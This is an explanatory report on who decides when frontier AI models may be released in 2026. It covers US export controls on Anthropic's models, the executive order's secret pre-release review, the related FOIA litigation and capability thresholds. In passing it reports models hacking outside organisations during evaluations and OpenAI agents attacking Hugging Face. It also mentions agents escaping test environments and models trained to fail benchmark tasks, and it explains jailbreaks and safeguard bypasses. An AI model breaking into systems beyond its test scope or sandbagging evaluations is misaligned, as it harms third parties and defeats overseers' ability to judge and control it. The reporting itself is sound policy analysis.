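# Who decides when a frontier AI model is safe to release

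## The release decision and who can make it

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Its developer normally decides when to release it, meaning make it available outside the company. In June 2026 the US government intervened in two such decisions. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to deny foreign nationals access to its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both off for every customer. Two weeks later OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released GPT-5.6 to a short list of partners that the government had approved, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported.

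In both cases, officials and companies argued about whether a model was safe to release without a shared standard for judging it. Rasser (2026) wrote in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the United States has no trusted, standardised process for evaluating the security risks of frontier models.

### The stages of release

Developers usually expand access to a model gradually. Before any release, their staff and automated agents use it internally for testing, programming and research. The developer may then release it to selected partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, and later to the general public, which is called a staged release. Some developers also publish the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model, so anyone with enough computing power can run a copy.

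In practice, these stages differ in how much the developer can take back. Internal use is the easiest to stop, but a model used only internally can still affect outsiders. Anthropic announced on 30 July that Claude had hacked three outside organisations during evaluation runs, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, and Google disclosed in September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies during a test of its hacking ability. None of those organisations was a customer for the model that broke into it.

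When a developer releases a model only to selected partners, it knows who has access and can close an account. Anthropic released Mythos 5 this way, far more narrowly than Fable 5. The law firm Greenberg Traurig explained in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with certain safeguards lifted.

General availability is also reversible, as long as the model stays on the developer's servers and customers reach it through an app or an API (an interface that lets a customer's software send requests and receive answers). Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 within hours. The withdrawal interrupted every business that had built the model into its own tools, and Anthropic could not take back the answers users already had. Those answers can matter because of distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of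 questions and trains a second model on the replies. The second model keeps some of the first model's ability after the original goes offline.

Nobody can undo the publication of a model's weights. Once outsiders hold copies, the developer cannot suspend access, repair the safeguards on those copies or watch for misuse. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) recommends that where harm may be widespread and hard to reverse, developers test for dangerous capabilities before deployment, set thresholds in advance and keep the option of rollback or shutdown. An open-weight release rules out rollback and shutdown, so the developer has to rely entirely on the tests done beforehand.

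A model can therefore be acceptable at one stage and unacceptable at the next. In the June dispute, Commerce allowed Mythos 5 to return to listed organisations on 26 June but kept the restriction on Fable 5. Mythos 5 came back first, even though it was the version with fewer safeguards, because a short list of known users made up for the missing protections.

Some people want the decision made before any of these stages. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "blocking the training or deployment" of models that reach certain capabilities without matching gains in safety, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reported that he also urged Congress to stop developers, for 60 to 90 days, from using their latest models to train successors. That rule would regulate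 internal use, which rules tied to release dates do not cover.

### What "safe to release" asks

Whether a model is safe to release depends on what it can do, whether its safeguards hold, and how much remaining risk is acceptable.

A capability evaluation tests what the model can do, usually with the safeguards switched off. Testers might give the model a piece of software and see whether it finds a flaw and writes working code to exploit it. A safeguard evaluation tests the model's trained refusals, the filters around it and the monitoring of accounts. Testers attack these and record what gets through. A technique that succeeds is called a jailbreak, and a universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviour.

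Both kinds of test produce evidence that a second team can check. More testing reduces uncertainty about capability and safeguards, but a failed search for a jailbreak does not prove that none exists. Anthropic conceded in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually, although no tester had done so after thousands of hours of attempts.

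More testing does not settle how much risk to accept. Suppose that 100,000 people each try once to misuse a model in its first month, and that the safeguards stop all but one attempt in a thousand. About 100 attempts succeed. Safeguard tests measure the failure rate, and capability tests indicate what those 100 people could then do, but the 100,000 is a forecast of human behavior that comes from neither. Whether 100 is too many also depends on what the same people could have done with existing tools (the question of marginal risk), how much the model helps defenders in the meantime, who would suffer the harm, and whether they had any say.

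Whether a model is safe to release can depend on facts that have nothing to do with the model. An administration official said that an Anthropic model needed to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps within weeks, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). By that reasoning, a model that is unsafe to release now could be safe a month later without any change in the model or its test results.

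The dispute over Fable 5 mixed all three questions. The government believed someone had found a way past the model's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow, that other public models could find the same software flaws, and that Fable's overall risk was comparable to that of models already on the market. Testers could check whether the bypass was narrow and whether rival models could find the same flaws. But even if everyone had accepted the results, the two sides would still have had to decide whether a narrow bypass justifies withdrawing a product from hundreds of millions of users. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to every company would halt nearly all new frontier models. Someone who thinks frontier models are too dangerous in general could agree with that prediction and see it as a reason to support the standard.

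No US agency had published a criterion for acceptable risk at the time of the June decisions. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June, directs agencies to set a threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". That threshold determines which models are reviewed, but it does not define what result would be good enough for release.

### Who decides in the United States

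The developer decides by default. No general federal statute requires a company to get permission before it releases a model, and companies can choose to hold models back. Anthropic did so in the spring, when it withheld an earlier Mythos model over cybersecurity risks. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, saw that episode as a reminder of how much the public relies on the discretion of a few executives. The firms that use a model have a different kind of authority, which covers only its use after release. Wang (2026) argues in *Final Authority in AI Governance* that a hospital or bank should have the final word on what an AI system does inside its own operations, but accepts strong upstream control over the most dangerous capabilities.

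The federal government tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and in May it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By November the government had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, according to Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*. Executive Order 14409 added a voluntary procedure for developers to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other partners receive it. The order's text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), states that nothing in the relevant section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

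Formally, a developer can refuse a government request to delay or limit a release. Anthropic refused when officials asked it to pause the release, and Commerce then sent the export control letter. Later that month, the government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 customer by customer, and OpenAI complied (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*). The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) asked how voluntary the review process could be after what had happened to Anthropic. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau that administers export controls, told a House committee that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models if they do not follow the order's pathway (S&P Global, 2026). One letter and one remark do not amount to a licensing system, but a company considering refusing a request has to take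 both into account.

### Export controls and the "deemed export"

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the US Department of Commerce require a licence before certain goods, software and technology go abroad. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the act through the Export Administration Regulations. In those regulations, "technology" roughly means information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item.

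When a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, the regulations treat the release as a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. For example, a California chip company that shows controlled designs to an Indian engineer on a work visa counts as exporting those designs to India. US citizens and lawful permanent residents do not count as foreign persons.

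BIS normally writes rules that apply to everyone, but it can also send a single company a private notice, called an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public comment. Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict semiconductor sales to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

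Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter of 12 June required a licence before Anthropic could export, re-export or transfer Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign person anywhere, including the company's own foreign employees. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* relays a Bloomberg report that the letter threatened criminal charges. Lutnick did not order Anthropic to cut off Americans, but they lost access too because Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality at short notice. A developer that could verify citizenship might have kept both models running for US users, so export control restricts release less than the June shutdown suggested.

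Lawyers called the order a first, in slightly different words. Greenberg Traurig called it the first known US use of export controls to regulate a particular frontier model on national security grounds. HSF Kramer called it the first use of such controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models. "Known" is a sensible qualifier, given that BIS does not publish its letters. Earlier controls had dealt mostly with chips. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have covered model weights, but the Trump administration declined to enforce it. (Several accounts say that the administration rescinded the rule in 2025. According to Miller & Chevalier (2026), BIS was still planning the formal rescission in mid-2026.)

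The novelty matters because it is far from clear that the regulations reach a person who merely uses a model. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, separates what the government might be controlling:

- **The weights** fit the definition of technology best. They never leave the developer's servers when customers use an API, so a control on weights would mainly affect the developer's own foreign staff, some of whom might be the people needed to fix the problem.
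- **The outputs** could count as technology if they contain information needed to build or use a controlled item, such as equipment for cyberattacks. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that the letter named the models themselves and identified no such item.
- **Access to the running model** is what the letter targeted in practice, and it has the weakest support in past rules.

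BIS's own record is the main difficulty on access. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that remote use of cloud software is not an export when no technology or source code changes hands, as the law firm Mayer Brown pointed out in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A person who types a question into Fable 5 receives an answer without seeing the weights, architecture or code. Congress has been considering a Remote Access Security Act that would give BIS authority over remote access. The House passed it in January, which suggests that its members thought BIS lacked that authority.

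The strongest part of the government's reply concerns distillation. If a foreign laboratory can use a model's answers to rebuild much of its ability, then access starts to look like a slow transfer of the technology. The Harvard Law Review essay answers with an analogy from software. The deemed-export rule covers source code, which programmers can read, but excludes object code, which machines run, even though a patient engineer can partly reconstruct source code from object code. The essay argues that there is little reason to treat a chatbot's replies more strictly than object code.

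Commerce also cited a rule about military-intelligence users in a defined set of countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown grants that the public record gives some basis for worrying about such users, but finds no precedent for a licence requirement on every foreign person regardless of country or purpose. An export lawyer writing in Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* was persuaded by the opposing argument that, if a bypass might give foreigners cyber capabilities, the cautious course is to stop access first and argue over the technical merits later. That is a reasonable explanation of why an official would want the power, but much weaker support for the claim that Congress granted it. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court to set the directive aside, partly on the ground that it exceeded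 the government's statutory authority.

Export law allows a more orderly method. Mayer Brown notes that BIS could identify the technical features of concern and publish a control for any model that has them, using a holding category for newly controlled items. Developers would then know in advance which models needed a licence. The letter of 12 June named two products but specified no technical features.

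### Powers in Europe, Britain and the US states

Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model and demand access to it, including its source code. Article 93 lets the Commission request that a provider reduce a serious systemic risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. Under Article 101, a provider that fails to comply faces a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has held these powers since 2 August 2026, a year after the duties on providers took effect, so it could not have used them on Fable 5 in June.

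Under European law, a provider can release a model without the Commission's approval, but the Commission may act afterwards. The clearest contrast with the American letter is the duty to give reasons. Article 94 gives providers the procedural rights of EU product law, so an authority must state the exact grounds for a measure and, except in urgent cases, hear the company first.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, evaluates frontier models in cooperation with developers, and it helped attack Fable 5's safeguards before launch. It can tell the developer and ministers what it found, but no statute lets it block a model.

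American states have mostly relied on disclosure and liability. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, with civil penalties for violations. It does not require approval before release. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let developers seek certification from private bodies in return for some protection in lawsuits, but they could still have released models without certification.

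Few governments have an established process for deciding whether a frontier AI model can be released. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh assessed 24 countries using public information up to 31 August 2026 and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for controlling deployment.

| Body | Legal basis | What it can order | Must it give reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Control of its own product | Delay, limit or withdraw its model at any stage | No general federal duty |
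| US Commerce Department (BIS) | Export Control Reform Act and Export Administration Regulations | A licence before foreign persons receive a controlled item; whether using a model counts is in dispute | Not publicly; the June letter gave no details of the concern |
| CAISI | Voluntary agreements | Nothing; it tests and advises | No; the agreements do not provide for public results |
| Agencies under Executive Order 14409 | Executive order, voluntary for developers | Nothing under the order; developers may offer up to 30 days' early access | No duty in the order to publish any |
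| European Commission | EU AI Act, Articles 92 to 94 and 101 | Evaluation, risk reduction, restriction, withdrawal or recall, with fines for refusal | Yes, to the provider |
| UK AISI | Cooperation with developers | Nothing; it tests and advises | No order to justify |
| New York State | RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | No veto before release; the state can seek civil penalties | Yes, when it brings a case |

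### Main events from April 2026

- **April:** CAISI hires a new director, who loses the job within days, according to Head Topics.
- **5 May:** CAISI announces testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.
- **2 June:** President Trump signs Executive Order 14409.
- **12 June:** Commerce restricts foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disables both worldwide.
- **23 June:** Legion LegalTech sues over the directive.
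- **26 June:** Commerce lets listed partners use Mythos 5; OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to approved partners.
- **30 June:** Anthropic restores public access to Fable 5, after 18 days.
- **21 July:** OpenAI announces that its AI broke into Hugging Face, an AI start-up.
- **30 July:** Anthropic discloses that Claude hacked three organisations during evaluations.
- **2 August:** The European Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models begin.
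- **28 September:** OpenAI halts the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raise safety concerns.
- **29 September:** Six technology companies sign a voluntary White House accord on safety controls and audits, described in Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).
- **4 October:** Trump announces a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, as reported by Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*.
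- **30 November:** Anthropic delays the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, and Amodei calls for a federal power to halt dangerous development.

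## Government review before release

The United States government reviews some frontier models before their release, but it has made public only an outline of the procedure, not the rules. The outline is in section 3 of Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, ten days before the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic. Less than two weeks before the signing, he had postponed a ceremony for a similar policy because he worried that it could dull America's technological edge, O'Brien reported for the Associated Press.

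The rejected May draft gave the government up to 90 days with a new model, and some industry officials wanted to cut that to 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), which compares the draft with the signed order. The signed order set the limit at 30 days and added the Secretary of Commerce to the officials whom the responsible agencies must consult.

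Much of the order concerns defence against hackers. It directs agencies to harden government networks and creates a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, which the White House launched in July as GOLD EAGLE. Section 3 deals with the models themselves. It gave the Treasury, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and the National Security Agency (NSA, the military's electronic intelligence service) 60 days, until 1 August, to produce a classified test of hacking ability and a voluntary framework for submitting models.

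### How a developer submits a model

The order's text in the Federal Register, together with what has come out since, gives roughly the following sequence.

1. The developer approaches the government while the model is still in development and asks whether it will count as a "covered frontier model". The order names no office to contact, though companies have sent at least some material to ONCD, the White House Office of the National Cyber Director. Not public: what the developer must hand over, and how long an answer takes.
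2. Government testers run the classified benchmark and compare the result with a threshold. Agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Not public: the tests, the threshold and the results.
3. If the model is covered, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days, under terms on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure. Not public: the terms themselves, and whether testers get the weights, a version with its safeguards off, or only what a customer would see.
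4. The testers reach a finding. The order has no provision for this step. It sets no passing result, no deadline for a reply and no way for a developer to dispute what the testers found. Not public: whether the framework fills these gaps.
5. The developer and the government choose "trusted partners" who will get the model early, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences. Not public: the criteria and the names.
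6. The developer releases the model to those partners and later to everyone else. Formally it needs no permission for either. Not public: whether the framework asks for anything more between the two releases.

The order's most serious gap on the question of who decides is that it does not specify what happens after a tester finds a problem. If a tester discovers on day 25 that a model can break into a power company's network, the order gives the tester no power to stop the release and does not specify whom to tell. A developer that has heard nothing by day 30 is free to release the model, although it might well hesitate after the June dispute.

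Two clauses near the end of the order limit how much its assurance against mandatory licensing protects developers. One preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, so the Commerce Department's use of export controls against Anthropic did not conflict with the order. Under the other, the order creates no legally enforceable rights. A company whose model stays with the testers for 45 days, or whose confidential details leak, therefore cannot sue based on the order alone, though it might have a claim under a contract or another statute. Developers also face informal pressure to participate, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq, because declining could damage their reputations.

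### What counts as a covered frontier model

The order contains no technical definition and leaves agencies to set the threshold. It does specify that the benchmark assesses "advanced cyber capabilities", so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would apparently fall outside the review.

Federal policy had previously sorted models by compute, the amount of calculation used to train them. Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order*, a law firm's guide for developers, identifies the move to a capability benchmark as a possible change of approach. A developer can work out its compute before training starts, but compute only roughly predicts what the model will be able to do. A capability test measures the danger more directly, but it can't be run until a model exists, and if the threshold is secret, the developer also has to ask whether its model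 meets it. This takes time, and Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that companies wanted to know early whether the models they were building would be covered.

The NSA Director makes the determination, after consulting the National Cyber Director and others. The meaning of "determination" is not entirely clear. On a narrow reading, the NSA Director sets the threshold and someone else applies it. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, takes the broader view that the NSA Director also has the final say on whether a particular model has crossed it. She points out that developers without security clearance might not learn how their own model scored. If so, a company's release plans could be affected by a result its engineers are not allowed to see.

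### What the 30 days run up to

The order gives the government a period of up to 30 days before developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners". Press accounts disagree about when that period ends. BGR and the Mondaq commentary follow the order's wording, but O'Brien described a review of up to a month before public release, and Axios wrote only of access before models "are released".

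OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to approved partners on 26 June and released it publicly on 9 July. A full 30-day review window ending at the partner release would have given government testers the model from 27 May. If the window had ended at the public release, they would have had it from 9 June, and outside companies would already have been using it during the last 13 days of testing. The order ends the window at the partner release, which lets the government test the model before outside companies have it but delays the defenders who are supposed to benefit from early access.

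The order's text leaves some points unclear. The phrase "other trusted partners" suggests that the government counts itself as one. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), filed in a lawsuit over the framework, describes the 30 days as exclusive access before the developer provides the model to any other entity. The order does not use the word "exclusive", and an outside testing company under contract to the developer may or may not be a "trusted partner". The order also assumes a staged release. It does not specify when the 30 days would start if a developer planned to release a model directly to the public or publish its weights.

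### Who does the testing

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, was doing this work before the order. It has worked with OpenAI and Anthropic since the Biden administration, and agreements in May 2026 brought the number of developers it works with to five. It says it has completed more than 40 assessments. Its budget is about $10 million, a small fraction of what Britain spends on UK AISI.

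The order does not mention CAISI. It gives the NSA the leading role on the benchmark and makes Commerce one of several departments to consult. According to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, which relies on unnamed people familiar with the matter, some administration officials were upset because they thought the order told a new group to do what CAISI was already doing. The article also says that officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told CAISI in June to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies put the order into effect, and that the White House had told it to take down the announcement of its work with Microsoft, Google and xAI.

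CAISI kept testing models internally and advising other agencies, but it stopped publishing its assessments. These had compared models' capabilities, and outside researchers could check and criticise them. Officials said the halt would last only while agencies implemented the order. The deadline for the framework passed in August, and in November Head Topics still described CAISI's public research as halted.

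There is a reasonable case for involving the NSA, whose staff know how real intrusions work and can test a model against secret techniques that a civilian centre may never see. Developers worried that security officials would be quicker to judge a model risky and slower to approve its release. OpenAI talked to the administration about preserving CAISI's power. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the White House on AI, cared less about which agency ran the tests and warned that an overzealous process under any agency could hold back deployment.

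The government was reviewing models before agencies had finished drafting the framework. It worked closely with OpenAI before the July debut of GPT-5.6, and Google said on 21 July that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release, as Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune.

### The framework finished in August

On 3 August a White House official said the voluntary framework had been complete by the deadline. The official declined to describe its contents, telling Axios that the White House would not share material with everyone just because it was unclassified. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, and the official said the administration was talking to "many more" companies.

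White House staff went through the document with industry representatives the next day. The chip maker Nvidia sent representatives, and companies that weren't invited learned nothing about the contents, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Only companies taking part in the process were to receive the details. Forlini, reporting on the same meeting, described the text as a current draft and wrote that it was unclear whether the work was finished. Government records disclosed later date the document 31 July, which supports the White House's account. In September, Semafor reported that only a few people had seen it and that pressure to release it had grown since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

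The framework's scope is known only at second hand. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) describes it as a review of certain models whose developers do not release their code to the public, but the group has not seen the text and is relying on others' descriptions. The order itself has no exception for open models, and Axios' sources said that open-source models came up at the August meeting. If the framework does exclude open models, it covers only models that a developer can still withdraw after release. A voluntary American procedure cannot reach Chinese open models anyway, and an administration might defend the exclusion on that ground, but this does not explain an exemption for American developers.

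### The Freedom of Information case

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from federal agencies, which must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies. Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, sent requests to four agencies on 7 August: ONCD, the Treasury, the Bureau of Industry and Security, and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. It asked for the framework's text, the participants, the terms on which they take part and the legal authority for the arrangement. It also asked the agencies to hurry, arguing that developers release new models every few weeks, so records about one round of decisions would be out of date by the next.

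ONCD replied that it would need more than 20 days because it had limited resources for the search. Two of the other agencies did not answer the request for faster processing within the legal time limit. Protect Democracy sued on 1 September. In its complaint, it seeks what it calls the "unclassified procedural and contractual architecture" and expressly excludes the classified benchmark and the coverage threshold.

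The first release came within two weeks, when the science office produced 132 pages, nearly all of them redacted. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found that they showed little except that Michael Kratsios, the office's director, and Ethan Klein, the US Chief Technology Officer, had taken part in the discussions. On 15 September Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four categories of record.

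ONCD answered for all four agencies on 30 October and withheld every record it had found. Its letter included a Vaughn index, which describes each withheld record and the legal ground for withholding it. The index lists 30 records totalling 60 pages, according to the summary in *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), from the small news site Bot Mutiny.

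| Withheld record | Date | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 31 July 2026 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security, with discussion of legal authority | 24 May 2026 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 emails and letters telling AI developers which partners the government had cleared | 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

Exemption 1 protects national security information, Exemption 3 covers material that another statute keeps confidential (here the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015), Exemption 4 covers confidential business information, and Exemption 5 covers internal deliberation and legal advice.

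The framework has only seven pages to cover how a model gets its designation, how the government protects it and how partners are chosen. That leaves little room for a testing method, so any detailed criteria are probably in separate classified documents. According to the dates on the list, officials were clearing partners five weeks before the framework was finished and were still doing so in mid-September. When asked for the legal authority behind the framework and GOLD EAGLE, the government pointed to discussion in an unsigned draft of an executive order, although a legal opinion identifying a statute would have been the more obvious record to cite.

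Exemption 1 applies only to properly classified information. The official who spoke in August implied that the framework was not classified, and Protect Democracy based its complaint partly on that remark. The official and the government's exemption claim could both be right, since an agency can classify a document after someone requests it, and a mostly unclassified document can contain classified parts. But the government also claims that it cannot reasonably separate any part for release, which would be true only if classified material ran through all seven pages.

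The government's Exemption 5 claim faces a different objection. Courts have long refused to let agencies use the privilege for internal deliberation to hide rules they actually apply, and the White House has described the framework as complete. But the government also relies on the privilege for presidential communications, which can protect final documents, so this objection would not defeat the whole claim. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of the exemptions as of 6 November.

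The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the government withheld the key documents despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy. How bad that looks depends on what the government had promised. The group's lead counsel, Deana El-Mallawany, had told Marcus that she expected a deal on a production schedule. A government lawyer could meet such a schedule by delivering a list of exemptions on the agreed day.

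### American testers first

In September the US asked that its agencies test new models before UK AISI does. The order's wording already suggests this sequence. If UK AISI counts as a trusted partner, its turn to test comes after the US government's 30 days. Otherwise the American procedure does not include it, and it depends on its own arrangements with developers. Axios reported in August that nobody outside the process knew whether a foreign government could qualify as a trusted partner, and British officials did not respond to its requests for comment.

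The US government has an understandable interest in going first. The order treats hacking ability as a national security matter, and a government that learns of a new attack first can repair its own systems before the knowledge spreads, even to an ally. Britain mostly loses time. If a developer schedules its release to partners 30 days ahead and the American agencies use all 30 days, UK AISI begins on the same day as the partners, unless the developer delays the release or gives both governments access at once.

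The developer also loses early findings from UK AISI, which attacked Fable 5's safeguards before that model launched, when the results could still change the product. Two independent teams are also more likely than one to catch a flaw in the model or expose a mistake in each other's methods. The American agencies could keep their head start and preserve most of that benefit if they tested on their own for ten days and left the other 20 for joint testing. They would have to trust their British counterparts with early results, which may be the real point of disagreement.

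### Which parts need to be secret

If the government published its benchmark tasks, the solutions would end up in training data, and later models would score well from memory. A developer that wanted to stay below the threshold could also train its model to fail those particular tasks. This is a good reason to keep the tasks, the answer keys and perhaps the exact threshold secret, but it does not justify secrecy about the kinds of risk under test, the agency that runs the tests or the consequences of a result.

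Cyber findings can also help attackers. A detailed report might describe a working attack on software that nobody has fixed yet, and Hickok accepts that adversaries would learn from a public benchmark which exploits the government can and cannot detect. The argument for secrecy is strongest for individual findings, but it weakens once most users have installed the fix, because the vulnerability is then much less useful to attackers. A list of trusted partners might need protection for longer, since a foreign intelligence service seeking an advanced hacking model could use it to choose which companies to break into. In the lawsuit, however, the government justified withholding the names mainly on the grounds that they came from confidential customer lists.

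The commercial argument for confidentiality covers much of what a developer hands over. Jenner & Block considers the order's confidentiality protections critical for companies that fear further spread of their models, including through public disclosure requests. A developer would not volunteer its unreleased designs if it expected them to become public. But the framework is a government document that applies to several competitors, so it is hard to see how it could be any one company's trade secret.

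The immaturity of the methods supports delaying their publication or clearly labeling the tests as provisional. A poor test can become a standard once published, and companies might advertise a pass as proof of safety when it proves very little. An agency could reasonably want a few months to try out its methods in private. But immature methods are also the most likely to contain errors, and outside researchers can only find errors in methods they can see. Immaturity has no bearing on the framework's legal basis, which should not depend on how good the tests are.

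The arguments for publication are mostly about the procedure. Protect Democracy argues that Congress cannot oversee a programme whose terms it has not seen, and that a company excluded from early access cannot find out why it was excluded. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), which the Center for Democracy and Technology also signed, warns of a loss of public trust. These groups want the text, the participants, the legal authority and the criteria for choosing partners released, none of which would require disclosing test questions. The White House has disclosed procedural details for the separate accord on internal controls that technology companies signed in September, announcing dates by which signatories are to hire an external auditor and have a board committee review their compliance, according to CNA's *US administration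 officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

Protect Democracy also uses safety research to argue for disclosing more about the tests themselves. About six weeks after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published their own analysis the same day. But researchers working on the same problem cannot tell whether the federal framework tests for agents that escape their testing environment. The comparison is imperfect, because OpenAI was describing a past incident and the government would be describing tests still in use. Still, the government would reveal very little by confirming in one sentence that the review covers escapes, and other laboratories would know whether they need to test for them themselves.

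Some oversight would be possible without publication. Hickok notes that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes. Auditors with security clearance could inspect the benchmark and check that the NSA applies the same threshold to every developer. This would address most of the concern about unequal treatment without making the benchmark easier to game, but it would not help a small company find out what the rules are.

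Most of the good arguments for secrecy therefore apply to the benchmark, which Protect Democracy did not ask for. Keeping the seven-page framework secret is harder to defend on those grounds, unless it contains thresholds or technical details unknown outside the process. The judge in the case can check whether it does, because the Freedom of Information Act allows a court to read withheld records in private.

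## Measuring capability against a threshold

The US government has not published its threshold or its test results, so developers provide the clearest public view of how test scores are used to judge a model. OpenAI and Anthropic both define capability levels at which they must protect a model more heavily. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra became the first model OpenAI placed at its highest level for hacking, and the company published much of its evidence.

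### From a threat to a verdict

Evaluators start from a threat, such as an amateur making a known pathogen. They cannot reproduce the whole threat in a laboratory, so they choose tasks that represent parts of it. They draw out the model's best performance on those tasks and compare its score with a threshold.

An amateur who wants to grow a pathogen needs practical laboratory skills that textbooks rarely teach. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of whether Astra could supply them. OpenAI asked scientists with doctorates to write out 52 procedures they had used themselves, add realistic mistakes and describe the failed results. This produced 156 questions about what had gone wrong. Twelve independent experts took the same test, and OpenAI set the threshold at 36.4%, the 80th percentile of their scores. Astra scored 48.44%, or 63.46% after OpenAI adjusted for questions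 the model refused to answer.

Astra passed either way, but a model that can explain a failed experiment does not necessarily enable an amateur to build a weapon. The amateur still needs materials, equipment and a way to avoid detection. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which defines the company's levels, calls such thresholds only "indicative". A group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group weighs the scores alongside other evidence, using "holistic judgment", and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. This discretion is useful because benchmarks can be faulty, and a group bound by benchmark scores would repeat those errors. However, it also means that nobody outside the company can predict the decision from the scores.

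A threshold can be little more than an informed guess. For its highest biology level, OpenAI gave Astra four tests based on laboratory data, and Astra fell short of the threshold on all four. In one test, the model predicts which variants of a virus shell will assemble properly (researchers use these shells to carry genes into cells). OpenAI set a preliminary threshold of 0.600 for the correlation between the predictions and the laboratory results. Astra scored 0.528 and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 0.529, so both would have exceeded a threshold of 0.5. OpenAI conceded that thresholds for the other three tests were difficult to set, and it relied partly on a survey of 14 experts.

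In established risk management, an organisation sets its criteria at the planning stage, before analysing the risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) compares that practice with frontier AI, which it finds lacks a stable scientific consensus because the technology is changing so fast. OpenAI, for example, had numbers for its biology thresholds but expects to change both the numbers and the methods as it learns more.

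Drawing out the model's best performance, which evaluators call elicitation, matters as much as choosing the tasks. OpenAI's policy is to test with the highest settings, the best available supporting software and a version of the model that rarely refuses. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on the model's capability, because someone may later find a better way to use the model.

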